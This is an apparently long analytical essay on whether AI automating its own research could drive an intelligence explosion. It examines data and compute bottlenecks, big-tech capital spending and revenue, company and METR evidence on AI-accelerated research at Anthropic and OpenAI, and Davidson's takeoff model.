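AI systems also need data to learn from. Patel credits data with much of AI's progress, and argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* that AI has made little clear progress in learning from less of it. He estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. For each professional skill, companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. If AI systems doing research had to wait for people to produce such material, adding more of these systems would achieve little.

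Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement over whether data would slow an intelligence explosion. Tom Reed, formerly of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects that it would, because much of what AI would need to learn has never been written down. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt would fail. He expects delays like these to lengthen the process by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading AI companies, reports a shortage of experts, including the specialists in attacking AI systems that his current project needs.

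Forethought's Tom Davidson replies that much more efficient learning must be possible, because people already do it. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with a tiny fraction of the data that the self-driving car company Waymo needed. If automated researchers found a way of learning that efficient, most of the shortage would disappear. Reed doubts they would find one, because he expects automated researchers to be worst at developing new approaches to learning.

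The data shortage is less severe in the work that matters most for an intelligence explosion. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel explains that a task is easy to train on if a thousand agents can attempt identical copies of it at once. This is possible for programming tasks, but to train agents to buy something on Amazon, somebody first has to build an imitation of the site, because Amazon would block them. AI can easily practise most of the programming in AI research, but not projects that take months, so a lack of data could delay the last steps of automation more than the first.

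Companies can also create data by having models attempt problems and keeping the answers that pass a check. This takes computing power, and Transformer reports guesses that AI companies use about a fifth of their computing power to generate data. Where this method works, companies that are short of data are limited by how much computing power they have to generate more.

### Measuring the limits directly

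Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data and should run experiments instead. One proposal is to randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare their progress. If teams with a tenth of the compute found half as many improvements, the elasticity of progress with respect to compute would be about 0.3. If they found only a tenth as many, that would suggest a much tighter bottleneck. Varying team size as well would show whether extra researchers can make up for missing compute, which Whitfill and Wu could only infer from prices.

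They also suggest taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them in larger ones. If most still work, companies can rely on small experiments. Another set of experiments would train old and new algorithms on old and new data, to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of data. Gundlach and his co-authors note that most older collections of web text are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the makers of one newer collection claim a tenfold gain. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if most progress came from data, but they add that AI could help produce and filter data too.

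To test parallel work, Trammell proposes giving the same task, such as speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, to larger and larger teams of agents for the same length of time. The period is fixed because a long project gets harder as it goes on, and researchers could mistake that for the effect of having too many agents. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the useful team size grows.

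A university can afford tests on small models, but these tests can't show which improvements still work at the largest scale. Ho and Whitfill point out that finding this out requires enough compute to train a frontier model, which very few organisations have.

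## How long research spending can keep rising

Very few organisations can pay for experiments at the frontier, because each generation of models has cost far more than the last. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a leading training run uses about $500 million of computing, and runs for the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Hardly anyone disputes the sceptics' premise that such growth must end, but people disagree about how much AI can improve before it does.

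### Spending on research and on customers

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, to total between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware, using Financial Times figures from earlier in the year, put the 2026 total at $725 billion, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025.

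Much of this money pays for things other than AI research, including ordinary cloud computing, Amazon's warehouses and the computers that run finished models for customers. But the total leaves out researchers' salaries and spending by other large investors in AI. SpaceX, for example, plans capital spending of $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting.

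In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that spending on computing for AI in the United States grew by over 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while computing capacity grew by over 200 per cent. A dollar therefore bought roughly 25 per cent more computing power each year. But their figures don't separate computing used for research from computing used to serve customers.

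No AI company publishes a breakdown of how much computing it has used for research and for customers over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) comes closest, using tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates to reconstruct OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025. The reconstruction excludes computing for customers and still shows roughly exponential growth. A company whose total budget stopped growing could keep its research growing for a while by moving computers from customers to research. But if research used a third of its computers, raising that share to two thirds would only double research compute, which is about 15 months' growth at 77 per cent a year. The company would also lose revenue.

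Research in the wider economy has grown much more slowly. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort rose by 4.3 per cent a year from the 1930s, doubling about every 16 years and taking more than 70 years to grow 23-fold. The four companies' capital spending is rising by 77 per cent a year, so it doubles every 15 months and would grow 23-fold in five and a half years. Slow growth allowed the country to keep increasing its research effort for generations. At their current pace, the companies will reach any given limit much sooner.

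### When spending would overtake the economy

The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* puts the American economy at about $30 trillion in 2025. If it grows by 5 per cent a year, including inflation, the four companies' starting figure of $730 billion in 2026 would be 2.3 per cent of GDP. The table shows when their spending would first exceed 3, 10 and 100 per cent of GDP.

| Annual growth in spending | Above 3% | Above 10% | Above 100% |
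|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 2027 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 59% | 2027 | 2030 | 2036 |
| 29% | 2028 | 2034 | 2045 |

The middle row uses a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion in 2027, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The bank may have counted more companies. The bottom row uses the recent growth in large technology companies' operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment.

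Spending could not approach 100 per cent of GDP, because people also need food, housing and health care. The United States puts roughly a fifth of GDP into investment of every kind, including homes, roads and factories. If their spending grew by 77 per cent a year, four companies would spend almost that much in 2030 and considerably more in 2031. These companies sell to the whole world, whose economy is nearly four times the size of America's, but measuring their spending against world GDP would delay each date by only about two and a half years.

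Falling prices matter more, because research depends on what the dollars in the table buy. If spending stopped growing but a dollar continued to buy 25 per cent more computing power each year, companies could still buy 25 per cent more computing power each year. Better algorithms add to this. After adjusting for them, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI output grew more than 21-fold a year, while spending grew about 2.4-fold.

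### Running out of GDP

The table also assumes that AI does not affect economic growth. The economist Basil Halperin is preparing a paper called "Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines". Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, summarise the concern as productivity growing too slowly to support continued investment in AI research.

The straight line that forecasters often extend on charts of AI capability comes from a period when computing power, staff and investment all grew exponentially. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that exponential growth in these inputs gets exponentially harder to sustain. If the economy can't keep increasing them at the same rate, capability will grow more slowly than the line implies, and distant milestones will arrive much later.

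Economists disagree widely about how much AI will enlarge the economy. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho contrast Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2 per cent to American GDP over ten years with predictions that the world economy could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. In their own model, GATE, AI-driven growth pays for much larger investments than would otherwise be possible.

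Even if American GDP grew by 30 per cent a year from 2027, spending that rose by 77 per cent a year would still pass 10 per cent of GDP in 2031 instead of 2029, and 100 per cent in 2039 instead of 2034. Its share of GDP would stay fixed only if GDP also grew by 77 per cent a year. Fast growth would make more difference later, because companies that spent a fixed share of GDP could still raise their budgets by 30 per cent a year.

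Halperin's concern is a good reason to expect the present spending trend to end. It is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because AI systems that improve themselves on existing computers would need little extra money. If those systems need more computing power to make progress, the objection becomes strong again.

### What slower growth in computing power would delay

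Whitfill and his co-authors estimated the cost of a slowdown in terms of METR's time horizon. They assumed that it depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, with experimental compute as the only research input. In the long run, this gives:

growth of time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here k is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent. Raising research compute by 1 per cent adds r times as much again, because it allows more experiments that improve algorithms. The team estimated k at about 0.45. With an r of 0.95, which they took from Ho and Whitfill's work on OpenAI, doubling both research and training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.85. If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon also grows half as fast, doubling every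 fourteen months instead of every seven.

The team then used OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which computing power grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50 per cent success rate by 2029, but the slowdown pushes this back to 2033. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower pace.

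To check the assumption that k is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but the gains were somewhat smaller for the largest models. When they allowed for this, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. The comparison covers only two families, which is limited evidence for a relationship that has to hold for models many times larger.

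The model also rules out an explosion driven by software alone, because it assumes that AI researchers can't replace experiments. Adding human staff as an input changes little. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The forecast therefore assumes that compute remains the main constraint, and we can't use it to judge whether it will.

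Its dates already look too late. The seven-month doubling time covers 2019 to 2025, but METR's later data show a doubling every 131 days since 2023. If AI improves faster, it passes more milestones before any slowdown can delay them, so the size of the delay depends heavily on how far AI has progressed by about 2028.

### Power, chips and local opposition

Even companies with enough money need time to build data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer, and that investors prefer to see results from one tenfold expansion before paying for the next. When Sam Altman of OpenAI sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

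There are already signs of delay. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The cut was less than 3 per cent of its budget and did not reflect a lack of demand.

Electricity will probably become a bigger obstacle. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a JP Morgan projection that companies will build 122 gigawatts of data centre capacity between 2026 and 2030. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If construction grew by 77 per cent a year, that total would mean about 6 gigawatts in 2026 and 56 in 2030, and the trend would then require another 100 in 2031 alone. More efficient chips would reduce these needs, but exponential growth would soon exceed even an ambitious five-year plan.

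Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That total is about 12 per cent of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026 alone, and developers can sometimes build elsewhere. Governments could have a larger effect by restricting the release of powerful models, since companies would then have less revenue to spend on the next generation.

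### Whether revenue keeps pace

Optimists reply that better AI pays for its own expansion, and Anthropic is their best example. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports from the company's prospectus that revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, sales exceeded running costs, including research, by $974 million, giving Anthropic its first operating profit in the six quarters on record.

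Quarterly revenue growth has since slowed, from more than 100 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45 per cent in the third. The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026) describes the 45 per cent as growth from a year earlier, but this must be growth from the previous quarter, because second-quarter revenue was already almost 15 times what it had been a year before. At 45 per cent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

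Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, spread over several years. If third-quarter revenue grew by 45 per cent, it was about $16.8 billion, and the commitments equal nearly 12 years of revenue at that level. The company has $131 billion in hand, but it still needs its rapid growth to continue.

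The companies that own the data centres are under more strain. According to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express's *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), the combined operating cash flow of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle rose by 29 per cent to $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, exceeding their cash flow for the first time since 2011. By the latest quarter, the gap had grown to $31.8 billion, and only Microsoft covered its capital spending from operating cash flow, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

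If cash flow and capital spending both started at $750 billion in 2026, and cash flow grew by 29 per cent a year while capital spending grew by 77 per cent, the companies would need $360 billion beyond their cash flow in 2027 and $1.1 trillion in 2028. They sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, so raising the 2027 amount looks feasible, but raising the 2028 amount looks much harder. Meta is already planning to raise $95 billion with support from Nvidia and other chip makers, which would therefore be helping to finance purchases of their own chips.

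Investors are growing wary of AI spending. In a Bank of America survey in November 2026, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the largest AI spenders to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16 per cent wanted companies to invest more. AI customers are more committed to spending. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets, and 73 per cent expected to raise them.

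Whether customers keep paying depends on what they get for the money, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. A gain that small could not pay for several more years of growth at 77 per cent. But the executives may have been judging by systems much weaker than those they will soon be able to buy, and Anthropic's revenue grew faster than any such forecast would have suggested.

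AI revenue is growing quickly, so a sudden collapse in research budgets looks unlikely. But research spending is now growing by 77 per cent a year. Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39 per cent in the third quarter and Microsoft's by 48 per cent, and spending growth near those rates looks much easier to sustain.

### What the remaining growth would buy

Companies could probably keep increasing spending at the present rate for two to four more years, though Bank of America's estimate for 2027 already implies slower growth. Growth of 77 per cent in 2028 would require over a trillion dollars of outside finance, and by 2030 or 2031 the sums would rival all other American investment. After that, spending might settle at a fixed share of GDP.

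If research keeps its share of the money and spends nearly all of it on computing power, research effort grows about 2.2-fold a year when spending rises by 77 per cent a year and computing per dollar by 25 per cent. When effort grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency improves each year by the yearly growth factor of effort raised to the power r. Once spending grows only as fast as GDP, effort grows by about 31 per cent a year if GDP grows by 5 per cent and chips keep getting cheaper.

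| r | Gain in efficiency over two years | Over four years | Yearly gain after spending levels off as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2-fold | 4.9-fold | 15% |
| 1 | 4.9-fold | 24-fold | 31% |
| 2 | 24-fold | 570-fold | 72% |

After four years, companies could also buy about 24 times as much computing power for training, and the larger training runs would improve AI further. These figures assume that money from outside pays for all the research effort.

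If AI systems took over the research and r were 2, the end of the spending boom would matter much less. Software 570 times as efficient could run 570 times as many AI researchers on the same computers, and progress could keep accelerating without a larger budget unless those researchers ran short of experiments. If r were 0.5, the same four years would yield fewer than five times as many AI researchers, and progress would slow once budgets stopped growing so fast.

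## Evidence from AI laboratories and trials of AI researchers

If AI systems have begun to do the research that improves them, the companies that build them should see the effects first. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research AI now does. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This finding may be the first sign of the feedback loop in a company's overall progress, but it doesn't by itself show that the loop can keep progress accelerating.

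### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the role its Claude models play in its research and development. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, with human supervision. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of tasks but completed none autonomously.

The rise is steep, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast the company gets results. If the 26 per cent refers to working time, Claude's part now takes no time, and people do the rest at their old speed, then research would take 74 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Claude's help with the other tasks would add to this, but the index doesn't show by how much.

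Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so switching to a new model that rates differently could change the index. Estimates of how much work Claude does also depend heavily on definitions. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in August 2025 said they could fully delegate up to 20 per cent of their tasks to Claude. Six months later, the index put the share of work that Claude led at under 1 per cent. The engineers were mainly talking about tedious tasks, and delegating those is very different from letting Claude lead a piece of research.

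OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates OpenAI published are less impressive. Its models succeeded without human help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam reports that over the first seven months of 2026 the models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that they did no better in July than on average. According to Help Net Security, people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

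Models do much better on METR's tests. Claude Mythos Preview completed three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, and Naam extrapolates about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the figure from inside OpenAI. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he concedes the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. METR's tasks have clear goals, whereas a busy researcher may leave out half of what an agent needs to know. A task also no longer counts as an unaided success if a researcher steps in to save ten minutes, even if the agent would have finished it alone.

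The lack of improvement by July is harder to interpret, because researchers may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide any improvement. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that its agents still need supervision, but weaker evidence that they have stopped improving.

The share of research compute that OpenAI spends on running AI coding systems must have started at 1 per cent or less, so its 100-fold rise is less dramatic than it sounds. A bigger share also doesn't guarantee more results. We calculate from the figures Naam cites that 10 per cent more tokens went with only about 1 per cent more experiments per researcher. The experiments may have been better ones, and agents also do useful work that isn't an experiment. But computers running coding agents aren't available for experiments.

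Both companies sell the systems they are describing, and both chose what to measure.

### How much faster researchers work

Anthropic's staff have reported increasing productivity gains from AI. In one of the company's earlier system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, heavy users reported a median gain of two times and a mean of more than three, as wunan noted in a post on the forum LessWrong. Engineers using Mythos Preview then reported a fourfold gain. By October 2026, staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

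METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and staff put little effort into them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's other objection, that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. If staff account for a third of research effort, even a true 12-fold gain would raise the total only 2.3-fold.

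Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and argued that it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

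Speed and value can also differ. Someone who writes ten reports a day instead of two is not five times as useful if nobody needed the other eight. METR (2026) therefore surveyed technical workers separately on how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it.

The best reason to distrust these answers is METR's randomized trial from 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent. Tasks took them 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it measured is out of date. But it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

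A second study began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) found that the new developers' tasks took about 4 per cent less time with AI, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR believes the true gain was larger, because some developers refused to take part or did not submit tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If she submits only the second five, the trial will find no effect.

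Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone supervises four agents for an hour, it isn't clear whether each task took an hour or 15 minutes. METR (2026) now calls this trial design unreliable.

A better experiment would compare the same AI researchers working with and without AI. METR thinks the result would be extremely informative, but The Decoder notes that the experiment would be hard to organise. A company competing with its rivals has a reason not to take AI away from half its researchers.

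### Why more code need not mean more discoveries

In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

METR's Thomas Kwa has tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for a researcher's total output. The answer depends on how much other work each piece of code requires. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every result takes coding and other work in a fixed proportion, then even instant coding can only double their output, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. On this assumption, they could use eight times as much code only if everything else had taken at most an eighth of their time.

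That is hard to believe of people who also have to choose problems, plan experiments and interpret results. Either AI has also sped up some of this other work, or researchers are using extra code in place of other effort, or much of the extra code contributes little. These possibilities have very different implications for the feedback loop. Kwa stresses that his modelling assumptions are his own and that others at METR disagree with them.

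The gain is easy to overestimate, as an example from The Decoder shows. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut a class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic seems unlikely to have assigned anyone to it for that long. So although the fixes were valuable, they didn't advance Anthropic's research by four years of an engineer's work.

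Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The method is called a shadow evaluation because the agents follow the same path as a human project. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

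Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge other people's attempts at their project harshly. Still, this result fits OpenAI's task data. Agents can do much of the work of research but still need someone to notice when it has gone wrong. For now, faster engineering mostly helps people who already know what they want to find out.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

One can ask whether a whole company has sped up even if nobody can measure how much AI helps each researcher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most thorough attempt to answer this so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They also examined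 records of training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and test results for unreleased models.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that it accepts access to their models and free use of them. METR also needs the companies' cooperation for future work. Anthropic had reasons to want both a high figure and a low one. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress might appeal to investors, but its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

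The more serious problem is that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

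The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The table shows how many times faster they rose afterwards, along with related estimates.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
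| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

A figure of 1.9 means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders do not have access to these models, so they cannot test whether the scores are accurate.

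METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, while the second would give more reason to doubt the 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant but questions how far it applies to complex work, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

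Larger training runs were an obvious possible explanation for faster progress. When Mythos appeared, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Compute growth could explain the later acceleration only if it had sped up, because the earlier rate of progress already included the effect of steady growth. METR, which could check Anthropic's records of training compute in different areas, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its conclusion doesn't cover the compute that Anthropic used for experiments or for running agents.

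METR explains in the opening of its assessment, which uncutnews.ch published in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, why it had thought a marked acceleration unlikely. Progress depends partly on compute and research has diminishing returns, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, 5 from growing training compute and 5 from better algorithms. If they now gain 19 while compute still contributes 5, algorithms must contribute 14, nearly three times as much as before.

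METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In this example, that would be 7.2 of the 9 extra points, and without AI the models would gain 11.8 points a year. The guess is very uncertain, and METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The guess relies partly on interviews and surveys, and METR could not compare Anthropic with a similar company that had stopped using AI, because there is none. The METR staff who worked on the project disagreed among themselves. Employees told them that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, though they saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

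Anthropic's own public estimate was lower. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it said AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but admitted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

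The two organisations therefore disagree more about how to describe the number than about the number itself. The description matters because Anthropic uses a certain level of acceleration as an early warning in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. McCandlish later said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

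### Other explanations for the acceleration

Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, lists several other ways to interpret the acceleration: a one-time jump, saturated benchmarks, metrics that Anthropic has gamed, or a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. He adds that it might even show diminishing returns to money or hardware.

Saturation is the least convincing of these. Scores usually rise more slowly as models approach full marks on a test, which would hide an acceleration. Saturation could still distort a combined index, because the best models' scores then depend on the few tests that aren't saturated.

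Gaming is more plausible. AI companies train models on tasks that a computer can check, and the AECI consists largely of such tasks, so METR concedes that the index may exaggerate real improvement. But constant tuning to the benchmarks would raise scores both before and after October 2025. It would create a false acceleration only if Anthropic tuned its models more heavily, or more successfully, after that date. The company could have done this without intending to cheat, by putting more effort into coding and mathematics.

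METR's finding about compute doesn't rule out a shift towards reinforcement learning. Total training compute could have grown at the same pace as before while Anthropic moved more of it to reinforcement learning, which happened to bring larger gains. METR did see compute figures for different areas, so it was better placed than outsiders to notice such a shift. If the shift explains much of the acceleration, AI contributed less than METR thinks. The gain from the shift would also fade once Anthropic had moved as much compute as was useful.

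Hanson's remark about diminishing returns is compatible with METR's result. A company that spends vastly more on AI agents to double its pace gets less for each extra dollar but still moves faster. Hanson also observes that programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI made them much more productive. This is weaker evidence, because total pay rises only if employers want enough extra software to outweigh the labour that AI saves. A commenter on the blog also replied that most companies have not yet made their first annual hiring plans since AI agents became so useful.

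A one-time jump is harder to dismiss. METR's comparison of the average pace in two periods can't show whether the pace is still rising in the second.

### A faster pace and a rising pace

Suppose a company's models improve by 10 index points a year, and AI assistants then double the speed of its research. If nothing else changes, the models improve by 20 points a year from then on. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would keep rising, perhaps to 30 points and then 45, but the two cases would look the same after the first year of faster progress.

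More AI help may only offset the growing difficulty of research, without speeding up progress. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude could rise from 26 to 60 per cent without the models improving any faster. Anthropic's index is therefore useful for judging how close the company is to full automation, but not whether progress will keep accelerating.

METR's figures can be used to estimate roughly how strong the feedback is. In the example with 10 points a year, algorithms contribute 14 points with AI and would contribute 6.8 without it, so AI has roughly doubled research effort. If this happened while the models gained 16 points, as Anthropic's did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, each point raised effort by less than 5 per cent, well below the 15 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculate is needed for self-sustaining acceleration. But if nearly all the benefit came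 with the last five points, each of those raised effort by about 15 per cent, which would put Anthropic close to the threshold. The calculation assumes that compute used to supply half of all progress and that METR's guess of 80 per cent is right, so it can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

The timing of the gains would therefore be more informative than their average size. METR saw some evidence that certain growth rates had risen further in recent months. It also found no bottleneck over the next year, but it is not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. According to Mowshowitz, METR had not expected much acceleration at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

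## Forecasts and surveys of experts

Greenblatt's figure was a forecast of how much faster one company would work in one year. Most published forecasts extend further into the future, and people often confuse the three events they describe: AI taking over the work of AI researchers, progress then speeding up for a while, and progress continuing to speed up without more people or computers. Sceptics doubt the third, which is self-sustaining acceleration. We can infer little about it from a confident forecast of the first. Suppose someone sees a 60 per cent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 and a 50 per cent chance that r will be above 1. That person should put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration by this route at 30 per cent at most, because other bottlenecks might still prevent it.

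### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) was the first detailed attempt to use returns to research to forecast how fast AI would advance. Davidson asked how long the "takeoff" would last, meaning the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

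Davidson measured the distance in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he thought it plausible that the figure was anywhere from 10 to 100 million. He then simulated how fast spending, better chips and better software would cover that distance.

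Davidson's model uses separate estimates of the return to research for hardware and software. From historical data, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about 5 doublings of computing power per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If cumulative spending on software research grows by 25 per cent a year, software improves by about 31 per cent a year. With his best guesses for every input, the takeoff would take about 12 years if driven by human investment alone, and 5 years if AI also automated research and other work along the way. When he ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median was about 3 years, and the middle 80 per cent of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

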